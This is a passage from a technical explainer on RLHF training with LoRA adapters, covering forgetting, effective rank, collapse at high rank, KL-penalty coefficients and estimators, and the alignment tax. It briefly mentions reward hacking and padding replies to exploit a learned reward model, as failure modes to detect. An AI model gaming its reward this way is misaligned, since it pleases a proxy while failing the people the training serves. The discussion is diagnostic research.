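where R is the average proxy reward. If the average rises from 1.0 to 2.4 on the training prompts and from 1.1 to 1.7 on the new ones, the gap is 1.4 − 0.6 = 0.8, and more than half of the training gain did not carry over.

Subtracting the reference model's scores is necessary because one set of prompts may be easier than the other. In *Structure Over Scale*, Kazakov and Javat (2026) trained a rank-8 adapter on 10,000 logic puzzles with verifiable rewards. The policy solved 3.3% of the puzzles during training and 11.8% of those in a separate evaluation set. Without the reference model's score on each set, we can't tell from these figures whether the adapter overfit.

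The new prompts must also lack the quirks of the training data. If the company splits its questions at random, questions from owners of the faulty router will appear in both the training and test sets, and the firmware habit will seem to generalise. Splitting by date or by product would reveal the overfitting.

### Damage outside the training prompts

Most of the detailed evidence on how adapters cause capability loss comes from supervised fine-tuning.

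*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman et al., 2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning. According to the summary in *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (Sliwa, Schneider et al., 2025), LoRA kept more of the model's earlier knowledge but improved less on the new task.

Thinking Machines Lab's results limit the claim that LoRA learns less. LoRA learned as well as full fine-tuning on datasets of typical post-training size, as long as the adapter covered all layers and its learning rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning. Adapters on the attention matrices alone did worse, even with as many parameters as adapters on the other layers. The researchers did not measure forgetting. If the earlier adapters forgot less partly because they learned less, a better-tuned adapter could forget more than they did.

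Sawada and Goyal (2026) found in *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off* that learning and forgetting both increased with adapter rank. They fine-tuned a 0.5-billion-parameter model on a mixture of mathematics, Czech–English translation and instructions in Hausa, and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. As they raised the rank from 4 to 512, perplexity fell from 6.10 to 4.38 on the training mixture but rose from 13.62 to 15.53 on Wiki text from a pretraining corpus. RLHF may not show the same pattern, since a higher rank brought no extra learning in Thinking Machines Lab's reinforcement-learning runs.

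Shuttleworth and colleagues examined the model's weights to find what causes forgetting. Singular value decomposition breaks a matrix into directions, each with a singular value that measures its strength. An intruder dimension is a strong direction in the fine-tuned matrix that has no close match in the original one. According to Sliwa and colleagues, the Shuttleworth study found that LoRA often causes less forgetting than full fine-tuning, but that some hyperparameter choices create intruder dimensions, which increase forgetting.

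A two-by-two example shows how the size of an update can determine whether it creates an intruder. Suppose the original matrix has strength 3 along the horizontal axis and 1 along the vertical, and the adapter adds strength only along the diagonal halfway between them. If the added strength is 1, the new matrix's strongest direction has a cosine of 0.97 with the horizontal axis, so it has barely changed. If the added strength is 4, the cosine falls to 0.85. With a cutoff of 0.9, only the larger update creates an intruder, although both updates have the same direction. A high learning rate or a large α can therefore produce intruders at any rank.

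Sawada and Goyal concentrated on how evenly an adapter uses the directions available to it. They measured this by effective rank,

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the i-th singular value of the adapter's weight change divided by the sum of them all. Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4. Singular values of 10, 1, 1 and 1 give about 2.2, because one direction dominates.

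Ordinary adapters had an effective rank well below their nominal rank. It was 145 at rank 256, 265 at rank 512, and only 361 at rank 896, the maximum for these matrices. Sawada and Goyal then added a term to the training loss that favours an even spread. At rank 896, this helped the model learn more, with perplexity on the training mixture falling from 4.77 to 4.38, and forget less, with perplexity on Wiki text falling from 19.6 to 15.3.

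The improvement may instead come from limiting the size of the weight change. An adapter designed to do this, without the extra term, reached 4.40 and 15.7. Sawada and Goyal acknowledge that their experiments do not separate this benefit from that of a more even spread.

They also measured how much of the total singular value was in directions without a close match in the original weights. The share was 96% after ordinary LoRA, 97% after LoRA with the extra term, and 94% after full fine-tuning of the same matrices. The model trained with the extra term forgot much less than the one trained with ordinary LoRA, so this measure doesn't distinguish models that forgot a lot from models that forgot little. The result doesn't refute Shuttleworth and colleagues, because the measure includes weak directions as well as strong ones and partly depends on arbitrary choices in the decomposition.

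### Adapters designed to forget less

Sliwa and colleagues propose LaLoRA, which restricts the adapter parameters that matter most to the model's existing abilities. Before fine-tuning, they run the model on a small sample of general data and estimate how sharply the loss would rise if each parameter moved. In the simplest version, this sensitivity Fᵢ comes from squared gradients. Training then minimises

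task loss + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ⁰)²,

where θᵢ is an adapter parameter, θᵢ⁰ is its initial value and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Parameters with a high sensitivity stay close to where they started, and the others move freely. When Sliwa and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model for mathematics, this gave a better balance of learning and forgetting than methods that choose what to protect from the model's activations or singular directions. A little substitute data was enough, which helps developers who don't have the original pretraining text.

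Other variants change the adapter's initial weights. MiLoRA starts from the weakest singular directions of the original weights, on the assumption that existing knowledge depends on them least. PiSSA starts from the strongest ones to learn faster. In Sawada and Goyal's comparison at rank 896, PiSSA learned the training mixture better than ordinary LoRA. It forgot more of the Wiki text but less code, so which method forgets less depends on the test.

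VeRA, SVF and TinyLoRA train far fewer parameters than ordinary LoRA. They had the lowest perplexity on Wiki text, about 13, but their perplexity on the training mixture was between 9.7 and 11.5, more than double LoRA's. An adapter forgets very little when it has barely learned the training data, so a developer should compare forgetting between variants that have improved the target task by similar amounts.

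These are results from supervised fine-tuning, and they address only capability loss.

### When a higher rank makes training collapse

Some reinforcement-learning runs with high-rank adapters fail completely, which can look like overfitting by an adapter with too many parameters. Kazakov and Javat trained Qwen 3 8B with GRPO on 5,399 hard mathematics problems, making one pass with verifiable rewards and no KL penalty. They kept α at 32 and changed the rank:

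| Rank | Accuracy | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.3% | 1.0 |
| 4 | 79.3% | 2.9 |
| 8 | 78.1% | 4.7 |
| 16 | 76.2% | 7.1 |
| 32 | 77.3% | 10.2 |
| 64 | 73.1% | 13.8 |
| 128 | 4.7% | 9.7 |
| 256 | 2.3% | 18.0 |

The gradual decline up to rank 64 is too small to support firm conclusions, since full fine-tuning varied by 13 points between random seeds. The drop at rank 128 is clear, but it isn't overfitting, because an overfitted policy does well on its training problems. The accuracies appear to have been measured on the training problems, since in the runs with larger batches they match the final points of the training curves. The model had also seen each problem only once.

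A batch of 64 responses covered only eight problems, so Kazakov and Javat tried batch sizes of 128 and 256 to make the updates less noisy. Ranks 128 and 256 still failed, and rank 64 now failed too, with accuracies of 8.7% and 6.0%. A second seed gave nearly the same results. This was a failure of optimisation, because the high-rank adapters never started to learn. At a batch size of 256, the training curves for all three ranks stayed close to zero throughout, while rank 8 improved slowly.

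Larger batches also cut the number of updates in the single pass from 674 to 168, so batch size alone may not explain the change at rank 64. Kazakov and Javat note that Thinking Machines Lab saw no collapse at rank 128 with the same base model, and conclude that the limit depends on the whole training recipe. Their runs also started from a base model without supervised fine-tuning, so it had to learn the answer format as well as the mathematics. RLHF is probably less prone to this failure, because the policy can already write acceptable replies and the reward model gives most of them different scores.

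Khan, Tafveez and Bhatti (2026), in *Plasticity vs. Rigidity*, found that the effect of rank also depends on the starting model. They trained five models of up to 1.5 billion parameters with GRPO, again using verifiable rewards, each for less than 24 hours on one graphics processor. Rank 256 worked better than rank 8 for a general instruction-tuned model and for one already trained with reinforcement learning. Rank 256 made training unstable for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a mathematics specialist, and Qwen3-0.6B nearly collapsed.

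In both failures, the training reward fell along with accuracy on separate mathematics problems, so neither fits the pattern of rising reward and falling capability. If the models had overfit, the training reward would have stayed high. Khan and colleagues suggest that noisy updates damaged models that were already close to their best on such problems.

A high learning rate can cause a similar collapse at a modest rank. In *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained rank-16 adapters on school mathematics. At a learning rate of 0.0005, Llama-3.2-3B scored 42.7% on test problems after supervised fine-tuning but only 0.15% after GRPO with verifiable rewards. At 0.00005, it scored 42.4% after GRPO. All four models trained with GRPO scored below 3% at the higher rate, including one that reached 84% at the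 lower rate.

Liu and colleagues tested each run's best checkpoint, and they saved the first one after 50 steps, so most of the damage probably happened by then. This suggests unstable optimisation rather than slow memorisation of the training problems. The higher learning rate is 50 times what Hugging Face recommends in its guide for GRPO with adapters. A developer could easily make this mistake by copying the learning rate from the supervised stage.

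### What the adapter's weights can reveal

A falling effective rank would be a poor warning of forgetting in reinforcement learning, even though adapters that forgot a lot had low effective rank. Liu and colleagues found that, across eight models, effective rank fell during GRPO at every learning rate they tried. In supervised fine-tuning, it rose at moderate learning rates after about the first 25 steps.

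To find the cause, they turned supervised fine-tuning into GRPO one change at a time. They first replaced the reference solutions with correct answers that the model had written itself, and effective rank behaved much as before. When they then subtracted the average reward of each group of answers, effective rank fell as in GRPO. Generating fresh answers during training made little further difference. They argue that subtracting the average cancels much of what the answers to one prompt have in common, which concentrates the remaining updates on fewer directions, and they support this with a proof for a simplified model. GRPO makes the same subtraction when the scores come from a learned reward model, so effective rank will probably fall in RLHF too, whether or not the run goes well.

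Kazakov and Javat's results show the same weakness. Their rank-128 adapter collapsed with an effective rank of 9.7, while their rank-32 adapter worked with 10.2. Their rank-256 adapter collapsed with a higher effective rank than any of the successful adapters. Effective ranks from different studies aren't comparable either, because Kazakov and Javat, like Liu and colleagues, square the singular values first, and Sawada and Goyal don't. For singular values of 10, 1, 1 and 1, squaring lowers the effective rank from 2.2 to 1.2.

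Weight norms measure the overall size of the adapter's change to the weights. The developer should calculate the norm of the whole term (α/r)BA, because the separate norms of A and B can mislead. If A becomes ten times larger and B ten times smaller, their product and the model's behaviour stay the same. A sudden jump in the norm just before the reward collapses would suggest that the optimizer steps were too large.

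Neither an adapter's norm nor its effective rank can identify prompt overfitting or reward hacking. Both are calculated from the adapter's singular values, which give the strength of each direction but not what the network uses it for. Two adapters with identical singular values have the same norm and effective rank, but one may change how the model handles support questions and the other how it handles algebra. Effective rank also stays the same when the whole adapter is doubled, even though doubling it changes the model's behaviour.

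Unchanged benchmark scores may also mean that the adapter was inactive during the tests. Khan and colleagues report that two of their models improved on the mathematics problems used for validation but scored almost the same as the untrained models on three competition benchmarks. For Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, seven of nine figures were identical and the other two differed by 0.1 points. They attribute this to the problems' difficulty, but evaluating the models without their adapters would produce the same result. A developer can rule this out by comparing a few outputs with the adapter on and off.

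Nominal rank is a setting, so it doesn't show what happened in a run, but comparing runs at different ranks can be informative. If raising the rank with the same initial step size doesn't increase the training reward, capacity probably wasn't the limit. If there is a gap between training and new prompts, more varied prompts, fewer passes or smaller steps are more likely to help than a lower rank. Going from rank 8 to rank 1 in the earlier example would still leave about a million parameters, which could hold far more than the 12,000 bits needed to remember a preferred kind of reply for each of 3,000 prompts.

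## The KL coefficient and the measured KL

The size of an adapter's weight change is a poor guide to how much the model's replies have changed. The measured KL directly compares the model's outputs with the reference model's. Runs with the same KL coefficient, β, can end up with very different measured KLs, so β is not a substitute for the measurement, though developers often report it as if it were.

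### Why the same β gives different drift

Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of his course on post-training, derives the policy that would maximise the usual objective exactly:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. The reward and β appear only as the ratio r/β, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. In the earlier example, "Yes" scored 1 and "No" scored 0, and the best policy at β = 1 put 0.73 on "Yes". Its divergence from the reference is 0.11 nats. If another reward model scores "Yes" at 10, the best policy at the same β puts 0.99995 on it, and the divergence is 0.69 nats. Reward models do differ in this way, because their training loss keeps falling as the gap between chosen and rejected responses widens. Longer training on the same comparisons can therefore spread the scores out.

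GRPO changes the reward scale during the run because it normalises the rewards for each prompt. It usually adds the KL penalty to the loss without rescaling it to match. In the earlier example, normalisation gave score differences of 0.01 the same effect as differences of 1. Relative to the original scores, the penalty is therefore 100 times weaker on the prompts where scores differ by only 0.01, and those differences are the least meaningful.

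The formula also describes an end point that most runs never reach. Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023) trained adapters at β = 0.02 and found that the measured KL kept rising throughout training (*Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization*). A higher learning rate or a larger adapter scale would normally reach the same KL in fewer steps. Two runs with the same β and the same number of steps can therefore drift by different amounts.

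The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that programs usually apply the reward model's score once, at the end of the response, and spread the KL penalty over the tokens. The token penalties add up, so the total depends on the response's length. If a reply of 200 tokens diverges by 0.1 nats per token, its total KL is 20 nats, and at β = 0.02 the penalty is 0.4 reward units. For a reply of 600 tokens with the same divergence per token, the penalty is 1.2. If the extra 400 tokens are padding that raises the reward model's score by 0.5, the added penalty of 0.8 outweighs the gain.

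Some programs average the penalty over the tokens instead. Both replies then receive a penalty of 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002, so padding a reply doesn't increase its penalty. To restore the original penalty on the 200-token reply, the developer would have to multiply β by 200. A value of β copied from another project is therefore hard to interpret without the code that applies it.

The logged KL has the same ambiguity. Suppose responses grow from 200 tokens to 400 while the divergence falls from 0.10 to 0.08 nats per token. A log of the per-token average shows a decline, but the divergence per response has risen from 20 nats to 32. The average also doesn't show where in a response the drift occurs. An average of 0.1 nats per token over 200 tokens could come from slight changes in wording throughout, or from a ten-token closing phrase at 2 nats per token with no change elsewhere.

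A KL reading also depends on the reference model and the prompts used. Lambert notes that the reference is sometimes an earlier reinforcement-learning checkpoint, in which case the reading leaves out any drift before that checkpoint. The logged value normally covers only the training prompts. If those are support questions, a policy that is 20 nats from the reference on them may have changed very little or a great deal on algebra, and the developer has to measure KL on algebra prompts to find out.

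### Fixed and adaptive coefficients

Since β doesn't fix the drift, a developer can choose the drift and let the program find β. Lambert traces this to the first RLHF work on language models, by Ziegler and colleagues in 2019. They set a target KL and adjusted β during training:

e = clip( (measured KL − target) / target, −0.2, 0.2 )

new β = β · (1 + 0.1 · e).

If the target is 6 nats and the measured KL is 12, the relative error is 1. The program clips this error to 0.2 and raises β by 2%. At that rate, β takes 35 updates to double, so a run with a high learning rate can stay above its target KL for some time. When the KL is too low, β shrinks and the policy can move further. PyTorch's *AdaptiveKLController* implements this method and takes a starting β, a target and a horizon that controls how strongly β responds.

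An adaptive coefficient makes runs easier to compare, because runs with different random seeds end up at about the same KL. But it makes the KL curve less useful for diagnosis. The controller keeps the curve flat, while the policy may still be changing at a constant distance from the reference, for example by replacing useful detail with padding. For this reason, β is worth plotting too. If β has to keep rising to hold the same KL, the reward is pushing the policy away from the reference harder than before. If the KL target is set per response, longer replies could also make β rise.

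Lambert reports that practitioners have since returned to a small fixed β, or to none. Hugging Face removed its adaptive controller when it rewrote its training library, and Open Instruct, another open-source library, uses a fixed β of 0.05.

### Estimating the divergence from samples

All of this depends on a measurement that is itself an estimate. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, describes three estimators that most training programs still use. Let ρ = π_ref(y)/π(y) be the ratio of the two models' probabilities for a sampled token or response. The estimators are

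k1 = −log ρ

k2 = ½ (log ρ)²

k3 = ρ − 1 − log ρ.

The program averages one of them over text the policy wrote. In the earlier example, the policy gave "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and "No" 0.1, while the reference gave each 0.5. The true divergence was 0.368 nats.

| Estimator | Policy writes "Yes" | Policy writes "No" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.588 | −1.609 | 0.368 |
| k2 | 0.173 | 1.295 | 0.285 |
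| k3 | 0.143 | 2.391 | 0.368 |

k1 and k3 are unbiased, which means that they are right on average. k2 is 23% too low here, although in other cases it is too high.

Schulman compared the estimators on pairs of normal distributions. With a true KL of 0.005, the standard deviation of k1 was 20 times the true value, against 1.42 times for k2 and k3. A developer would need about 40,000 independent samples with k1, but about 200 with k3, to reduce the standard error to 10% of the true value. The bias of k2 was 0.2%. With a true KL of 0.5, the three standard deviations were much closer (2, 1.73 and 1.7 times the true value), and k2 was 25% too high on average.

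Schulman concluded that k3 appeared strictly better than k2, since it was unbiased and at least as steady. But k3 isn't always steadier than k1. In the table, its standard deviation is 0.67, against 0.66 for k1. k3 becomes very large on tokens that the policy rarely samples but the reference often would. If the policy samples a token that has probability 0.001 under the policy and 0.5 under the reference, then ρ is 500 and k3 is about 493. One such token in a batch of 10,000 adds 0.05 nats to the average per token, so a spike in a k3 curve may be due to a handful of tokens.

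A true KL is never negative, but k1 is negative whenever the policy gives a token less probability than the reference does. An average over a small batch can therefore fall below zero by chance, especially early in the run when the true value is tiny. A large or persistent negative reading usually has another cause, such as scoring responses that the current policy didn't write, perhaps because the program generated them with older weights or different sampling settings. If the responses in the example had come from the reference model, k1 would have averaged −0.511.

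k3 would not have revealed the mistake. It can't go below zero, and on those same responses it would have averaged 1.27, more than three times the true KL. The documentation of PyTorch's *k3 kl token estimate* warns that on text from any other source the result is still a non-negative divergence, but no longer an estimate of the KL. It is worth logging k1 next to k3 for this reason, even though k1 is noisier.

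Some programs clamp k1, replacing every negative value with zero. This reduces the noise but adds a large bias. In the example, the clamped average is 0.529 instead of 0.368. In Schulman's case, where the true KL is 0.005, it would be about 0.042, more than eight times too high. A run that logs clamped values will seem to drift quickly at the start even if the policy has hardly moved.

Programs may also clip large log-ratios. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, analyse a penalty that limits each response's log-ratio to between −τ and τ. Their bound on the sampling error grows in proportion to 1 + 2βτ, so a smaller τ gives a steadier estimate. But clipping also introduces a bias that doesn't disappear with more data and is largest for the runs that have drifted the most. If τ is 20 nats, for example, a response with a log-ratio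 of 60 counts as 20.

The bound also shows that part of the error shrinks only with more prompts, however many responses the policy writes to each. With 1,000 responses in total, one response to each of 1,000 prompts will usually give a better estimate than 100 responses to each of ten.

A developer who measures KL at only a few checkpoints can use a better method that takes more compute. At each position in a sampled response, both models assign a probability to every token in the vocabulary, so the program can calculate the divergence at that position exactly instead of estimating it from the one token the policy chose. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) develop an estimator of this kind in *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models*, using Rao–Blackwellization, a general variance-reduction technique. The estimate still depends on which responses the policy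 samples, but each position's contribution is exact and can't be negative.

### Why a good estimate can be a bad penalty

Training programs use these estimates in two ways. PPO for RLHF traditionally subtracts the estimate from the reward as a constant, and reinforcement learning then makes heavily penalised responses less likely. GRPO popularised adding the estimate to the loss and differentiating it. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) shows that differentiating an accurate estimate generally gives the wrong gradient of the KL.

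The KL depends on the policy's weights in two ways. Changing the weights changes the log-ratio of each response, and it also changes how often the policy writes that response. Differentiating the estimate on responses already sampled captures only the first effect. With k1, the derivative for one response is ∇log π(y), and its average over the policy's responses is

Σ π(y) ∇log π(y) = Σ ∇π(y) = ∇1 = 0,

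because the probabilities always sum to one. The penalty adds noise to each update and, on average, no pull towards the reference. A run like this may have β = 0.1 in its settings and effectively no KL penalty.

k2 has the opposite combination. Its value is biased, but its derivative is log(π/π_ref) · ∇log π(y), which has the correct average. The derivative of k3 points, on average, along the gradient of KL(π_ref ‖ π), the divergence with the two models swapped. (Tang and Munos call this the reverse KL, while Lambert uses that name for the original order.) Kezhao Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, likewise base their advice on the gradient that each choice produces.

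Swapping the models matters little when the policy stays close to the reference. In the "Yes" and "No" example at β = 1, the best policy gives "Yes" a probability of 0.73 with the intended penalty and 0.71 with the swapped one. At β = 0.1, the probabilities are 0.99995 and 0.95, so the policy with the swapped penalty outputs "No" about 1,000 times as often. Tang and Munos found a similar pattern in language models. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems with verifiable rewards, using k3 as a loss gave similar reward at a given KL to using the correct gradient. When they trained the model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter model, starting from a large KL, the correct gradient steadily reduced the KL, while k3 reduced it only a little.

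Even if the gradient for each token is correct, a penalty calculated separately for each token ignores that token's effect on later ones. For example, an opening word such as "Unfortunately" may commit the policy to a reply that the reference would rarely write. Tang and Munos reduced the KL faster in the imitation experiment when they included the effects on later tokens.

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics with verifiable rewards, placing k1 or k3 in the reward or in the loss, with β from 0.05 to 1. Training was stable with k1 in the reward, which gives the correct gradient, and with k3 in the loss, despite its bias. Training was often unstable with k1 in the loss, probably because of the noise it adds, and k3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every β.

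k3 fails when used in the reward because of the bias that Shah and colleagues derive. For a one-word reply, the average gradient of this penalty is the gradient of KL(π ‖ π_ref) minus the gradient of KL(π_ref ‖ π), so training lowers the difference between the two divergences. That difference is zero when the policy matches the reference, but it is 0.368 − 0.511 = −0.143 when the policy puts 0.9 on "Yes", so the penalty rewards drifting from the reference.

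Of the two stable options, k1 in the reward produced better models than k3 in the loss. For Qwen at β = 0.05, the average relative improvement was 6% on mathematics tests and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. For Llama, it was 16% in mathematics and 4% in the sciences. So the choice of estimator can affect scores outside the training task even when β is the same, although three science subjects are a narrow test of general capability.

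None of these gradients is exact when the responses come from an older version of the policy, as happens when a program takes several steps on one batch. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines how to reweight the responses to correct for this. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reports that k2's gradient also becomes biased then, though generally less than the others. It also describes a combined estimator that uses k3's value for logging and k2's gradient for updating the weights.

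An unsuitable estimator can also distort the logged KL. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) trained language models that generate text by diffusion instead of word by word. With k1 in the loss, the measured KL fell far below zero and the gradients grew out of control. One likely reason is that the quickest way to reduce k1 on a fixed batch is to make its responses less probable, whether or not this brings the policy closer to the reference.

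### An experiment with adapters

Sun and colleagues ran the most direct test of how an adapter and a KL penalty interact in RLHF with a learned reward model. They used LLaMA 7B and AlpacaFarm, an open-source set of data, models and evaluation tools for RLHF. AlpacaFarm already included a supervised model, a reward model trained on human preferences, and a policy trained with PPO and full fine-tuning. Sun and colleagues repeated only the PPO stage, on 20,000 instructions, with a rank-8 adapter on the attention matrices.

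They set α to 64, which gives a scale of 8. An α of 1 lowered the win rate by about 6 points. They kept β at 0.02 and subtracted the penalty from the reward, but varied the formula for the penalty. One option was an estimate of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences of the policy and the reference from the midpoint between them.

The win rate is how often a group of language-model judges preferred a model's answer to that of OpenAI's text-davinci-003 on 805 instructions. The adapter results are averages of three runs after 100 steps:

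| Model | Penalty | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | – | 37.0% |
| PPO, full fine-tuning | clamped k1 | 46.7% |
| PPO, adapter | clamped k1 | 47.5% |
| PPO, adapter | k1 | 46.7% |
| PPO, adapter | k2 | 47.1% |
| PPO, adapter | k3 | 49.0% |
| PPO, adapter | Jensen–Shannon | 49.8% |
| PPO, adapter | none | 48.2% |
| PPO, adapter | none, stronger dropout | 48.4% |

Removing the penalty did not lower the win rate, and Sun and colleagues suggest that the adapter itself acts as a regulariser, since most of the network stays frozen. But their measurements show that the policy could still drift far from the reference through a rank-8 adapter. By step 180, the KL, calculated over the full vocabulary on 28,000 tokens, was about six times as large without a penalty as with k1, so the penalty at β = 0.02 was preventing much of the drift.

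k3 in the reward also let the KL grow quickly, as the calculation with "Yes" and "No" would predict. It didn't cause the collapse that Shah and colleagues saw, perhaps because β was smaller and the runs were short.

Win rates were highest when the KL from the reference model was between about 0.05 and 0.12 nats per token (10 to 24 nats for a 200-token reply). Win rates fell noticeably above 0.12, so the adapter did not prevent over-optimisation, at least as these judges measured it. The range applies to one reward model and one dataset, so it isn't a general limit.

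Sun and colleagues propose watching the relation between reward and √KL for signs of over-optimisation. Reward rose linearly with √KL until √KL reached about 0.4. Beyond that, in runs that deliberately maximised the KL, reward levelled off or fell. But a √KL of 0.4 is a KL of 0.16 nats per token, and win rates had already started to drop at 0.12, so the warning would have come too late in this experiment.

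They also tested factual accuracy by asking the models for biographies of 183 people and checking what share of the stated facts was correct:

| Model | Correct facts | Facts per reply | Tokens per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 39.7% | 19.3 | 121 |
| PPO, full fine-tuning | 34.5% | 37.1 | 248 |
| PPO, adapter, KL penalty | 39.4% | 26.7 | 171 |
| PPO, adapter, Jensen–Shannon | 38.2% | 30.7 | 199 |
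| PPO, adapter, no penalty | 38.4% | 33.9 | 218 |

The adapter avoided nearly all of the precision loss seen with full fine-tuning, but length may explain part of the difference. The models with lower precision mostly wrote longer biographies, and a longer biography has to include less familiar facts. Length probably doesn't explain all of it, because the adapter without a penalty stated almost as many facts as the fully fine-tuned model and was still 4 points more accurate. Separating the two effects would require comparing replies of equal length.

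The study can't show that the adapter made the KL penalty unnecessary. Sun and colleagues lacked the hardware for full fine-tuning, so they couldn't test a fully fine-tuned model without a penalty, which might have done just as well. The released model they used for comparison had also trained for the equivalent of only 40 of their steps, while the adapters trained for 100. The small differences in win rate are also uncertain. The reported standard errors, of 0.3 points or less, reflect variation between runs. With only 805 instructions, the choice of instructions adds an uncertainty of nearly 2 points to each win rate, although this partly cancels out when models answer the same ones.

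### What a β sweep can show

A β sweep repeats a run with several coefficients, keeping everything else the same, and should include β = 0. If the KL curve at β = 0.1 looks like the one at zero, the penalty isn't working. The penalty may be a k1 loss with a gradient that averages to zero, or the rewards may be so large that the penalty has little effect.

The developer should save checkpoints throughout each run and plot their quality against measured KL as well as against β. After the same number of steps, a run with a larger β will normally have drifted less, so it may have kept more of its general capability because it learned less. Comparing checkpoints at the same KL controls for this difference in drift. If the curves coincide, the penalty works much like early stopping, as Gao and colleagues found for gold reward. If the run with the larger β scores better on benchmarks at the same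 KL on the training prompts, the penalty has changed the kind of drift as well as the amount. Differences between random seeds can easily be as large as these effects, so each setting needs more than one run.

The effect of β depends on the type of reward. Tang and Munos found that a larger β let the policy reach the same training reward at a lower KL. With verifiable rewards, that is probably a real gain in efficiency, but with a learned reward model it may be a gain in proxy reward alone. Shah and colleagues, again with verifiable rewards, found that increasing β reduced performance. That finding is a poor reason to choose a low β when the reward model is easy to exploit.

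A sweep over β can't identify the fault. If raising β from 0.02 to 0.1 halves the measured KL and restores the algebra scores in the customer-support run, the problem could have been padding, habits that fit only the training questions, or accidental damage to other skills, because a larger penalty limits all three. A low KL doesn't rule out reward hacking either, since some exploits need only a small change in the text.

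### Recipes without a KL penalty

Many developers now train without a KL penalty against a reference model, which Lambert describes as common for reasoning models trained on verifiable rewards. In his example, OLMo-2-7B was trained with GRPO at β = 0 for about a million responses. The reward climbed while the measured KL rose and then fluctuated, a pattern he considers healthy.

The penalty is also disappearing from recipes for models that use tools. According to Lambert, the developers of GLM-5 removed it to speed up improvement, and Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to K3 use neither a KL penalty nor a reference model. Lambert and his colleagues tried a small penalty when training TMax, an agent that works in a computer terminal. The penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they set β to zero in the final recipe.

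These developers still limit how the policy changes, but they compare it with the model that generated the responses. In large training systems, that model's weights are often slightly older than the weights in training, and separate programs may calculate the two models' probabilities differently. Over many turns of tool use, the mismatch can make training unstable, so newer methods ignore tokens whose two probabilities differ too much. This restricts each update, but many small updates can still take the policy far from where it started.

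A KL penalty can help with the same instability. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on arithmetic puzzles with responses from policies up to 20 updates old. Training was unstable without a penalty but stable at β = 0.005, with either the k1 estimator in the reward or k3 in the loss.

Lambert attributes the shift to verifiable rewards being much less prone to over-optimisation than reward models. This argument doesn't apply to RLHF, where the reward model becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from the text that people compared to train it. A company that copies β = 0 from a mathematics recipe into its customer-support RLHF run removes a limit on drift where drift is more dangerous.

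Setting β to zero may also mean that the training program stops measuring the KL, because without a penalty it doesn't need the reference model's probabilities. The developer can still measure the KL at each checkpoint by having the policy reply to a fixed set of prompts and calculating the replies' probabilities with the reinforcement-learning adapter on and off. If the set includes prompts from outside the training task, the developer can also see how far the policy has drifted on those.

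## Why general capability falls during RLHF

Capability loss appeared as soon as developers applied RLHF to a large general-purpose model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced InstructGPT, reports that this training lowered GPT-3's scores on several public tests, including reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), common-sense sentence completion (HellaSwag) and French-to-English translation. The paper calls this an alignment tax because training the model to give answers people preferred made it worse at other tasks.

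The KL penalty did not prevent these losses. The objective already charged the policy at every token for diverging from the supervised model. To repair the damage, Ouyang and colleagues added a third term:

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref ) + γ · E_pretrain[ log π(x) ].

The new term is the average log-probability the policy gives passages from GPT-3's pretraining data, and γ sets its weight. Each update then raises both the reward and the probability of ordinary text. Adding the term greatly reduced the regressions, and people liked the answers about as much as before. On a test of truthfulness, the smallest model trained this way did slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size, but the larger ones did better.

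Reinforcement learning may not have caused the whole drop in benchmark scores, because InstructGPT was compared with the original GPT-3 and had also gone through supervised fine-tuning. The benchmarks also tested skills that customers rarely needed. Classification and question answering made up about 18% of the prompts, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. More than 96% of the training data was in English, so the model got very little training in reading French.

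### The price of each remedy

In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023), Lin, Lin and colleagues isolated the effect of the last training stage by comparing each model with the instruction-tuned model it started from. They trained OpenLLaMA-3B to be helpful and harmless, mostly by rejection sampling fine-tuning. Each round of this method selects responses by best-of-n sampling with a learned reward model, then trains the policy on them as supervised examples.

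As the reward rose, reading comprehension and translation kept falling. Scores on common-sense questions first rose and then fell. A developer who tested only common sense early in the run would have concluded that RLHF was improving the model's general abilities.

Lin and colleagues then compared several remedies: stopping training early, penalising changes to the weights, penalising changes to the output probabilities, training through LoRA, and averaging the weights from before and after RLHF. All of them, including the LoRA adapter, reduced the alignment tax but gave up some reward. Averaging gave a better trade-off than nearly all the others.

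The averaged model has the weights

(1 − c) · θ_before + c · θ_after,

where c is between 0 and 1. With an adapter this is very easy to do. The frozen weights are θ_before, and the adapter's contribution is (α/r)BA, so the average is

W + c · (α/r) · B · A.

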